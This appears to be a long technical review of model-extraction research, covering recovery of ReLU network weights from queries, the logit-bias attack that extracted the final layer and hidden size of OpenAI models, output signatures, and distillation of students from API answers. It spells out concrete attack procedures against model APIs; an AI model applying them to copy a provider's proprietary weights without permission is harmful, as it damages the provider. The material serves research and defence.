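Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes. It had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. The majority test got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, but it flagged all ten as uncertain, so the client would know to check them again. They also have faster methods, based on linear equations, for the first two layers and the last one, and these found every sign correctly.

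The majority test took about four minutes per unit. A computer can test the units of a layer in parallel, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that a machine with 256 cores would need 32 minutes for the whole network. An exhaustive search would have to try 2²⁵⁶ combinations for each layer.

But the 32 minutes cover only recovering the signs. According to Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not test the earlier step of recovering each unit's weights up to a factor. When Foerster and colleagues ran both steps in one program, the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time on larger models, and recovering the weights took almost all the rest. They completely recovered a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. The 1.2-million-parameter result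 therefore shows that signs are no longer the obstacle, but it does not show that anyone had extracted a network of that size and depth.

Foerster and colleagues also found that testing more points does not always help, as about 15 points gave nearly the same result as 200. Some units have weights so similar to their neighbours' that the client cannot move one without moving the others, and the test can then return the wrong sign with high confidence. They criticise earlier work for measuring progress on networks trained on random data, which behave differently from networks trained on real images.

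### What theory guarantees

These attacks work well on many networks but aren't guaranteed to succeed. For instance, the client may never find a critical point of a unit that rarely switches, and two units with almost the same critical points would be hard to tell apart.

The efficient algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka for networks with one hidden layer avoids these problems because it aims for a copy with a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs, rather than the exact parameters. A copy that merges two nearly identical units is therefore good enough.

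Daniely and Granot gave a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly recovers three-layer networks (two hidden layers and an output layer). It applies only when the weights meet conditions that exclude special coincidences. If the cryptographic assumptions behind the hardness results hold, no efficient algorithm can recover all networks with six or more hidden layers.

Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-unit network can fit a given list of inputs and outputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that a client that chooses its own inputs is unlikely to face this difficulty, because it can look for critical points instead of working from whatever examples it receives.

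### When the provider returns only labels

If an API returns only labels, the client can't see the slopes but can still find where the label changes. To recover a linear classifier, the client takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it has a point on the boundary. With enough of these points, it can determine the weights and bias up to a positive factor. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as with probabilities.

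In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces, and it can bend where a hidden unit switches on or off. The client follows the boundary until it finds a bend. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows what the client can learn from one bend. Let n be the vector perpendicular to the boundary before the bend and n′ the one after it. If a is the vector of the unit's weights, then n′ = n + γa for some number γ. From labels, the client can find the directions of n and n′ but not their lengths, so it learns only that a lies in the plane containing both. A second bend caused by the same first-layer unit gives another plane, and the two planes generally share only the line along a.

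Suppose the unit has three inputs and weights (2, −3, 0). At one bend, the perpendiculars point along (1, 0, 0) and (3, −3, 0), which span the plane of vectors whose third entry is zero. At another bend, they point along (0, 0, 1) and (2, −3, 1), which span a second plane. The two planes share only the multiples of (2, −3, 0), so the client has found the weights up to a scale factor.

A client that sees only labels cannot determine the scale of the scores, just as it couldn't determine the scale of the linear secret. Adding the same amount to the scores of all classes doesn't change the label either, so the client cannot recover the scores and can at best match the labels everywhere.

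In 2025 a group that included Carlini and Shamir claimed to have extracted networks from labels in polynomial time. Their largest example had 832 units across four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this claim in a 2026 paper titled *Is the hard-label cryptanalytic model extraction really polynomial?* They argue that the attack's assumptions become less realistic in deeper layers, and that the number of queries needed to meet them can grow exponentially with depth.

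Biswas and colleagues offer some evidence that depth is a problem in practice. Their program builds on the code of the 2025 attack and reads gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights, none of which a real client could see. Even so, it recovered no ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network. They then trained the missing parts of their copies on the original networks' labels. For two networks that classify photographs into ten classes, the finished copies agreed with the originals on 56% and 58% of inputs. On their two smallest synthetic networks, agreement was at least 98.9%. The paper is a working draft and does not settle the dispute about query counts, but it shows that a partial recovery can be far from a working copy.

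### Unknown architectures and other kinds of network

Carlini and colleagues needed to know the architecture in advance, but later attacks on fully connected networks recover the layer widths along with the weights. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, are more complicated. They slide a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and often take the average or maximum of neighbouring results, which is called pooling.

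Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, infer a convolutional network's structure from the weight vectors that the client recovers at critical points. A convolutional unit depends on only a small patch of the image, so its weight vector is zero everywhere else. The width of the patch gives the kernel size, and the smallest distance between patches gives the step by which the kernel moves. Patches cut off at the image's edge show that the network pads its input with zeros. If the network uses max pooling, it also has kinks where two values tie for the maximum, and the distance between their patches gives the size of the pooling window.

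Liu and colleagues tested existing attacks with this addition on networks with two convolutional layers, and recovered both the architecture and the weights. Recovering one of these networks took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes when the client could see the full outputs. Finding the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries. The method also works with labels alone, because the client gets the same vectors from bends in the decision boundary. To test more varied designs, they built a network with three convolutional layers and recovered its whole architecture. Judging by its layer sizes, that network has only about 800 parameters.

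Another 2026 paper, *Navigating the Deep*, improved weight recovery for fully connected networks and combined it with sign recovery in one complete attack. It reports extracting at least eight layers of networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, where earlier methods barely reached the third layer. This answers much of Foerster and colleagues' objection, at least for depth.

Researchers have also extended the attacks to other activation functions with a kink, such as Leaky ReLU, which multiplies a negative sum by a small constant instead of replacing it with zero. In the deepest layer where Biswas and colleagues' program found no ReLU units, it found between 51 and 57 units in the Leaky ReLU version of the network. This may be because a Leaky ReLU never blocks a signal completely. The advantage did not appear in every layer or architecture.

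Smooth activation functions have no kinks, so the client has no critical points to find. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with sigmoid units, which are smooth, still determine its architecture and weights up to trivial changes such as reordering the units. But his proof assumes perfect knowledge of the output, which a client with limited queries does not have.

### Why transformers are different

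Large language models are transformers, and they differ from the networks above in almost every way that matters to these attacks, including size. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter on their largest network. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters would need 30 billion queries, which would take about a year at 1,000 queries a second. There is no reason to expect a deep network to need so few queries per parameter.

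Subtracting the slopes on either side of a critical point works only when the rest of the network is linear nearby. Most transformers use smooth activation functions, and even one with ReLU units would not be linear between its kinks, because its attention heads multiply quantities that all depend on the input.

The inputs are also an obstacle, because a client cannot add 0.01 to a token. Replacing one token with another changes many numbers inside the model at once and can switch many units on or off. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list as open problems both transformers and discrete inputs such as text, where slopes are not well defined because the input cannot change gradually.

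Finally, sampled answers are too noisy for these attacks. The differences in the worked example above are a few hundredths, and real attacks on small networks measure far smaller ones. To estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 10⁻⁶, a client would need to sample the answer about 250 billion times. Where APIs have also returned scores, the scores have exposed the last layer, which is linear, but not the layers beneath it.

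## What a language-model API discloses about the weights

The attacks on small ReLU networks start at the input and work towards the output. Language models are vulnerable at the output, because their last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

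In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference in size to extract W from commercial OpenAI models, up to an ambiguity that no query can remove. They describe their attack as the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer.

### A model with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary consists of four tokens, A to D, and h is 2. The rows of W are (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, 4). The client sees neither W nor the hidden states, only the logits:

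| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| D | −7 | −5 | −1 |

The column for prompt 3 equals the column for prompt 1 minus 1.2 times the column for prompt 2. Any further prompt also gives a combination of those two columns, because any pair of numbers is a combination of (3, 4) and (5, 0). The number of linearly independent columns, called the rank, therefore stays at 2 however many prompts the client sends, so the client learns that h is 2. The client needs more than h prompts, because with only two it could not tell whether a third would raise the rank.

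The first two columns also serve as a copy of W, with rows (10, 10), (7, 5), (8, 0) and (−7, −5). Multiplying this copy by (1, −1.2) gives the logits for prompt 3. The copy equals WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The client cannot find G from logits, because W applied to a hidden state x and WG applied to G⁻¹x give the same logits. The scaling of units in a ReLU network is ambiguous in the same way.

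In real models, rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others, so the exact rank doesn't reveal h. Carlini and colleagues instead compute singular values, which measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. They tested this on six open models whose weights they could check. For LLaMA 65B, they correctly found an h of 8,192, give or take two. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because its hidden states vary in only 757 directions. With the best choice of G, the typical error in the entries of W was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

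### Getting the logits out of a restricted API

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. A log-probability is the token's logit minus a term that is the same for all tokens, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The API also accepted a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the client could add to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a word.

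Suppose the most likely token is "the" and the client wants the logit of "helix", which is 12 lower. "Helix" would never appear among the top five, but if the client adds a bias of 20 to it, it rises to 8 above "the", and the API returns both log-probabilities. Subtracting the bias from their difference gives 8 − 20 = −12. One query can measure four tokens, with "the" as the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find h alone, the client needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

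Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost by biasing the model to write the same token over and over. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token, so it counts as a new prompt and reveals four more logits. They also showed that a client can recover logits without log-probabilities by raising a token's bias until it becomes the model's top choice. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the original top token's. Their best version takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are available.

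Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. Their work was complicated by OpenAI's API, which returned slightly different probabilities when they repeated a query, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. They used the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens to identify which copy had answered, since biasing other tokens does not change that gap.

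### Costs and accuracy

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

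OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the team extracted W only from ada and babbage, with typical errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, and then deleted the data.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 full outputs, whose singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. From this they inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters at a time. The measurement is much better supported than the guess. The hidden size of babbage-002 is not a power of two, and in a later paper Finlayson and colleagues treat 4,650 as an upper limit.

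### What share of the model this is

The matrix W has one entry for each pair of a token and a hidden number, so its number of parameters is the vocabulary size times h.

| Model | Vocabulary × h | Parameters in W | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 50,304 × 512 | 26 million | 37% |
| Olmo 3 8B | 100,352 × 4,096 | 411 million | 5.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 × 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
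| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 × 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

The share tends to fall as models get wider, because most of the other weight matrices grow with the square of h. The client also doesn't learn all of W. For Llama 3 70B, the unknown matrix G has 67 million entries, about 6% as many as W.

This layer cannot write text without the hidden states that the rest of the network computes. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of its disclosure, and Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing a model's hidden size would not help a competitor improve its own model. A client does learn the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, and can then get further full outputs with fewer queries. In the toy model, the logits of A and B for a new prompt determine those of C and D. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each new output would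 take 800 queries instead of 20,000, which helps anyone who wants to train a copy on full probabilities.

### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One such measure, refusing queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the logit bias altogether would stop it, but customers use the bias to control what the model writes.

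A provider could also add random noise to the logits. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a hidden size of 64. Even with noise as large as the logits, the attack recovered the hidden size, although the error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest making the hidden size look larger by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers. They made GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, look like a model with 1,024.

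### Output geometry as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should consider leaving the leak open, because it lets customers check which model they are using. The outputs of a model with a hidden size of 2 all lie in one plane, and another model's outputs lie in a different plane. Similarly, an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M did not fit the checkpoints just before or after it. If the logits change but the plane does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. But a client that has found the plane can easily forge outputs that lie in it.

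Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a stricter test. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The hidden states then lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. The toy hidden states all have length 5. If an output is a times the first column plus b times the second, the fixed length requires

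a² + 1.2ab + b² = 1.

Prompt 3, with a = 1 and b = −1.2, satisfies this. The average of the first two columns lies in the correct plane, but it gives 0.8, so it is a forgery.

Finding the ellipsoid of a large model takes a lot of money and computing time. The number of outputs a client needs grows with the square of h, and the number of queries grows with roughly its cube. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, collecting enough data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like gpt-4-turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling h makes it 64 times slower. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that fitting it for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but they warn that this is a rough extrapolation and cannot rule out a faster method.

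Anyone who knows the ellipsoid can check an output with little computation. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring providers to give the ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipsoid. The check works only if the API returns log-probabilities, and any change to the weights or the outputs destroys the signature.

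A signature can also come from the order of the tokens alone. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but the toy model can produce only 12, because each of the six pairs of tokens swaps places twice as the hidden state turns through a full circle. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that, for larger models, the share of orders the model can produce shrinks faster than exponentially as h grows. After a single training step on Pythia 70M, none of the full rankings they tested were still possible. They also prove that building a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard in the worst case, but they do not know how hard a typical case is.

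Token rankings also leak information about the weights. Tokens that rise and fall together in the rankings across many prompts have correlated logits, and under some simplifying assumptions a client can use these correlations to estimate W up to G. On Pythia 70M this gave a fair approximation of W, but it was much too coarse to forge the signature.

This result weakens another of Carlini and colleagues' suggestions, replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A client can ban the model's top choice, ask again, ban the next one, and continue until it has the whole ranking. However, the number of queries is a strong deterrent. Finlayson and colleagues used up to 65,536 rankings of 50,304 tokens, which would take about 3.3 billion queries to collect this way. A provider that wants to show rankings can also limit them to the top h tokens. For Pythia 70M, these shorter rankings were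 enough to distinguish the model from a closely related one, but the matrix a client could recover from them was less similar to the original than the related model's matrix was.

### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the layers beneath are nonlinear. Researchers have since made progress on separate parts of a transformer, though with access that no commercial API gives.

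Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a single attention head that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number, a weighted average of x·v over the vectors x in the sequence. The vector v is secret, and the weights depend on a secret d × d matrix M. When the sequence has one vector, its weight is 1 and the head returns x·v, so d queries give v. When it has two, the weight of one of them is a logistic function of a linear expression in M. The client can calculate this weight from the answer, undo the logistic function as it would for logistic regression, and get a linear equation for the entries of M. After d² such queries it knows M exactly. For d = 4,096, the total is about 16.8 million queries.

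This method needs arbitrary vectors as inputs, whereas an API accepts tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that with several heads, as in real models, different parameters can produce the same function.

Transformers also contain feed-forward blocks, which are small networks with one hidden layer. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports recovering the directions of the hidden weight vectors in such blocks, even though their smooth activation functions have no kinks. The attack then holds these directions fixed and uses more queries to fit the remaining parameters, producing a close functional copy of the block. It assumes the client can choose the block's inputs and read its raw outputs, but in a deployed model the client can reach each block only through other layers.

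Khilar argues that a model's outputs don't contain enough information to recover the weights below the last layer, so better techniques will not solve the problem. In his toy model, the inputs to a feed-forward block vary in only 8 of 64 directions. The weights for the other 56 directions never affect the output, so the client cannot recover 1,792 of the 2,048 entries in the block's first matrix. This does not seem to be the main obstacle to making a working copy, because the client doesn't need those weights, just as it doesn't need the order of the hidden units in a ReLU network. Khilar's examples rule out recovering the original parameters in full, but he leaves open whether a client could recover the part that does affect the outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

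### What APIs still return in 2026

According to Finlayson and colleagues, by September 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have restricted log-probabilities because of the risk of extraction, and that OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text.

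Some providers have also restricted the inputs their APIs accept. Prefilling, which some APIs support, lets the client write the beginning of the model's answer. DeepSeek's API still supports it, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Estimating logits from sampled text by repeating each prompt would take far too many queries. The attack on the last layer needs the logits of thousands of tokens for each of thousands of prompts, and most of those tokens are extremely unlikely. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about once in a billion samples.

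### Learning a model from sampled text

For some language models, sampled text is provably enough to build a close copy. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) treat a model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens. In each conditional query, the client chooses the first t tokens and receives a random continuation. A text API offers similar access, but the chosen tokens may include part of the model's own answer, so the client would need an API that allows prefilling.

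Their theorem covers distributions of low rank. For each length t, there is a table with a column for every beginning of t tokens and a row for every continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The distribution has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S.

One example is a hidden Markov model, a machine that is in one of S hidden states. At each step it emits a random token that depends on its state, then moves at random to another state. The probabilities of being in each of the S states contain all the information the past gives about the future. Every column of the table is therefore a mixture of the same S columns, one for each state, so the rank is at most S.

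Liu and Moitra prove that a client can learn a copy of any distribution of rank S with a number of queries and a running time polynomial in S, T, the vocabulary size and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the probability the copy gives to any set of sequences is within η of the original's. The client can then generate text from the copy without further queries.

The algorithm resembles L*, which represents each state of an automaton by a string that leads to it. For each length, the client finds at most S beginnings such that the probabilities of continuations after any other beginning are approximately a weighted combination of the probabilities after these. To generate text, the copy tracks the weights and updates them after each token. Small errors in the weights would compound, so the copy corrects them at each step by solving an optimisation problem. Queries are essential because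 learning hidden Markov models from random samples is believed to be computationally hard in general. These models can encode parity functions whose answers are sometimes wrong.

The theorem doesn't make large language models easy to copy, because low-rank logits do not imply a low-rank distribution. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which can raise the rank. In the toy model, the probabilities for enough different prompts have rank 4, although the logits have rank 2.

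The rank of a capable model is also enormous. Suppose a model correctly repeats any list of ten words, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, more than half the time. There are 10³⁰ such lists. Consider the part of the table whose beginnings and continuations are these lists. In every column, the entry for the correct list is larger than all the others combined, and a matrix with this property always has full rank. So S is at least 10³⁰, and making a number of queries polynomial in S is infeasible.

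## Training a student on a language model's answers

A client can compete with a provider without having its model's weights. The client collects answers from the provider's model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. This method is called distillation. In a well-known version from 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's logits, which suited developers who owned both models and wanted a smaller one that cost less to run. A client of an API usually gets only sampled text, which is often enough to train a useful student, though not an exact copy.

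### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

The client starts by choosing prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests from its own customers. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) used 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including reasoning, coding, summarisation and deliberately ambiguous requests. Hasan also tried picking the prompts on which the student and the teacher disagreed most, but this did not consistently beat a random selection with a fixed share from each category.

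The client then sends the prompts and saves the answers. If it can check them, for example by running the code, it can throw away the wrong ones.

Finally, the client fine-tunes the student, which means that it takes a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and continues its training on the saved pairs of prompt and answer. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer y after the prompt x, and adjusts the weights θ to raise it. Formally, it minimises the sum of

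−log p_θ(y | x)

over all pairs. Only the tokens of the answer count towards this loss. Kim and Rush introduced the method in 2016, and *SODA* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to distilling models that return only text. Hasan uses a cheaper variant that freezes the student's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Suppose the client asks the same yes/no question many times and the teacher answers "yes" 75% of the time. A student that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average log loss of 1 bit. As the student's probability of "yes" rises, the loss falls to a minimum of 0.81 bits at 75%, then increases again. That minimum is the amount of randomness in the teacher's answers. The best student therefore has the teacher's probabilities, although the client never saw them.

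### How much the answers can say about the weights

Sixteen million answers, the number Anthropic reported in February 2026, cannot determine the weights of a large model. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens and the vocabulary has at most 131,072 tokens, so that one token carries at most 17 bits. Together, the answers carry at most

16,000,000 × 1,000 × 17 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ bits.

A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each takes 8 × 10¹² bits, about 30 times as many as the client's 16 million answers can contain. (The trillion is illustrative, not a known figure for Claude.) By the counting bound for queries, the client would need at least 470 million such answers to single out one setting of the weights. If every setting is equally likely beforehand, a client with 16 million answers has a chance below one in 2^(7.7 × 10¹²) of naming the right one.

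The client could ignore the order of the hidden units, which does not affect the answers, but this would reduce the number of bits required only slightly. A layer of 10,000 units has about 2^118,000 orderings, so ignoring their order saves about 118,000 bits per layer, or about 10⁸ bits across a thousand such layers.

The margin is smaller for later campaigns. The largest one in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) had over 151 million exchanges, or about 2.6 × 10¹² bits on the same assumptions. That is a third of the bits needed to store the weights. If the answers averaged more than about 3,100 tokens, they would contain more bits than the weights.

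But 17 bits per token is far too high, because most tokens are easy to predict from the text before them. On average, an answer gives no more information about the teacher than the student's excess loss, the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's randomness. In the yes/no example, that is 0.19 bits per answer. Suppose a pretrained student starts with an excess loss of half a bit per token on the teacher's text. Sixteen billion tokens then carry at most 8 × 10⁹ bits, or one gigabyte, while the weights take up a thousand gigabytes. The larger campaign's 151 billion tokens would carry at most about nine gigabytes.

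The same calculation explains why the student doesn't need the teacher's weights. The half bit per token measures all the information about the teacher's answers to these prompts that the pretrained model lacks. Pretraining has already given the model grammar, most common facts and some programming ability. The client also doesn't care about most of the inputs that the counting bound covers, such as random strings of tokens. It wants good answers to the prompts that its customers will send, and many different sets of weights give those.

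### Does training make a model learnable?

Training is itself an efficient learning algorithm, so a client that has the developer's examples can match the model's accuracy using no more computing time than the developer did. This does not imply that every trained model is easy to copy, since a client may not have those examples.

But the developer may have spent a great deal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the spending of leading US laboratories on training computation in the billions of dollars. The client also lacks the training examples. Replacing a training set of ten trillion tokens with text from the teacher would cost it $500 million at $50 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable model given in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The argument would hold even if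 the copy cost as much as the original, so it does not show that copying is cheap.

Copying a model sometimes takes as many examples as training the original. Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers follow no pattern. A client that gets one phone number per answer needs a million answers to learn them all, which is as many examples as the developer needed.

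The other extreme is a function of d bits that depends on only k of them, known as a junta. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, uses juntas to show how much less computation distillation can take than learning. Finding the k bits from noisy random examples is believed to take on the order of dᵏ operations, which is ten billion for d = 100 and k = 5. Once a network has learned the function, a client can find the bits with on the order of k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) queries to the network, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For δ = 1% that is about 250 queries, ignoring constant factors. The method works for any network architecture and doesn't require access to the weights.

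Language models resemble the junta when their developers found good answers by a long search. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that pass a check. If a model solves a type of math problem once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes 500 tokens, it writes about 500,000 tokens for every correct solution. Each verdict of "right" or "wrong" gives only about 0.01 bits of information on average. A client that buys a correct solution from a teacher pays for 500 tokens and can train its student directly on it.

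This saving depends on whether the student can generalise from the solutions. If an answer doesn't show how the teacher reached it, as with the product of two long numbers, the student may learn little from it. Reasoning traces are therefore more useful to a client than bare answers.

### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà's theory of distillation assumes more access to the teacher than its answers provide. In PAC-distillation, an algorithm receives a teacher f from one class of functions, the source class, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. It must output a function g from another class, the target class, that approximates f to the usual PAC standard, set by ε and δ. The only change from PAC learning is that the algorithm receives f instead of f's answers at the random inputs. If f is a neural network, the algorithm gets its weights.

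Under this definition, ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough for distillation if the target class can approximate every teacher to any accuracy and there are at most countably many possible inputs. This number doesn't depend on the size of either class. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it is 300 inputs.

The proof arranges the inputs into larger and larger finite sets X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which together cover all inputs. For each set, the target class must contain a function that agrees with f on all of it, because a copy with a small enough error on a finite set makes no errors there. The algorithm draws n random inputs, finds the first set that contains them all, and outputs a function that agrees with f on that set. The copy's error can exceed ε only if the set misses more than a fraction ε of the inputs, and the chance that all n random inputs land inside such a set is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same calculation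 gave the figure of 300 random tests for checking a hypothesis.

An API client cannot use this algorithm, because the algorithm needs the values of f on an entire finite set, which may be astronomically large. The theorem's count includes the random inputs but not the uses of f. For example, if both classes are the same family of pseudorandom functions, the distillation algorithm outputs the f it was given and needs no samples, while an API client can't do noticeably better than guessing.

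Access to the weights also saves computation. If the teacher is a network that has learned a decision tree, finding a small tree from its answers alone is NP-hard in general. Boix-Adserà gives a polynomial-time algorithm that uses the network's hidden units. It assumes that every partial path through the tree, such as "x₃ = 1 and x₇ = 0", is a linear function of the hidden units' outputs. The algorithm tests short paths for this property and extends only those that pass.

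Boix-Adserà tried the algorithm on networks that had learned small, synthetic random trees over 100 input bits. For trees of depth 5, it made about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible tests. To two decimal places, four of the five recovered trees agreed with the original on all inputs, and the fifth agreed on 97%. A client that sees only text from a language model can't run any of these tests.

If the student is too small to match the teacher, the goal can only be a student nearly as good as the best function in its class, which Boix-Adserà calls agnostic distillation. For some pairs of classes, the number of samples this requires grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, even though the algorithm is given the teacher itself. The junta result is the main part of the theory that an API client can use, because it requires only queries. Experiments are needed to determine how well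 language models transfer through text.

### What students have learned

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues questioned this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but automatic tests of knowledge and ability gave much worse results. The students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well, and more imitation data made them worse at factual questions. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which raters without time to check facts could mistake for ability. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to matching ChatGPT was that the open base models were too weak.

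Those base models were small by later standards, and the teacher's answers contained little explicit reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a more successful experiment with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples from R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, while R1 scored 79.8%. The same base model scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's examples. This is good evidence that imitation can take less computation than reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek tested its own models. The student was also trained on R1's full reasoning, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic replace with summaries.

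A student may need far fewer examples than that. Also in 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. It then solved 15 of the 30 problems on the same competition, up from 8, though the size of the gain is uncertain with so few problems. The 1,000 examples cannot have taught the model much mathematics, so they probably taught it to make better use of what it already knew, for example by working longer and checking its steps. This would also explain why Gudibande and colleagues saw so little improvement on factual questions, since a student has to learn facts one by one, like the entries in the phone directory.

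Ordinary fine-tuning works less well as answers get longer, because the student learns by continuing the teacher's text but in use continues its own. If it has a 1% chance at each token of drifting into text unlike its training data, it will do so in more than 99% of 500-token answers. On-policy distillation corrects this by training the student on answers it wrote itself. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), when the teacher returns only text, the client has to turn the teacher's answers into useful feedback on what the student currently writes.

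In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research train the student with the help of a second model, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns by reinforcement learning to get higher scores. As the student improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, so its feedback adapts to the student. A student with 14 billion parameters performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on a set of real users' chat prompts, and the method consistently did better than fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

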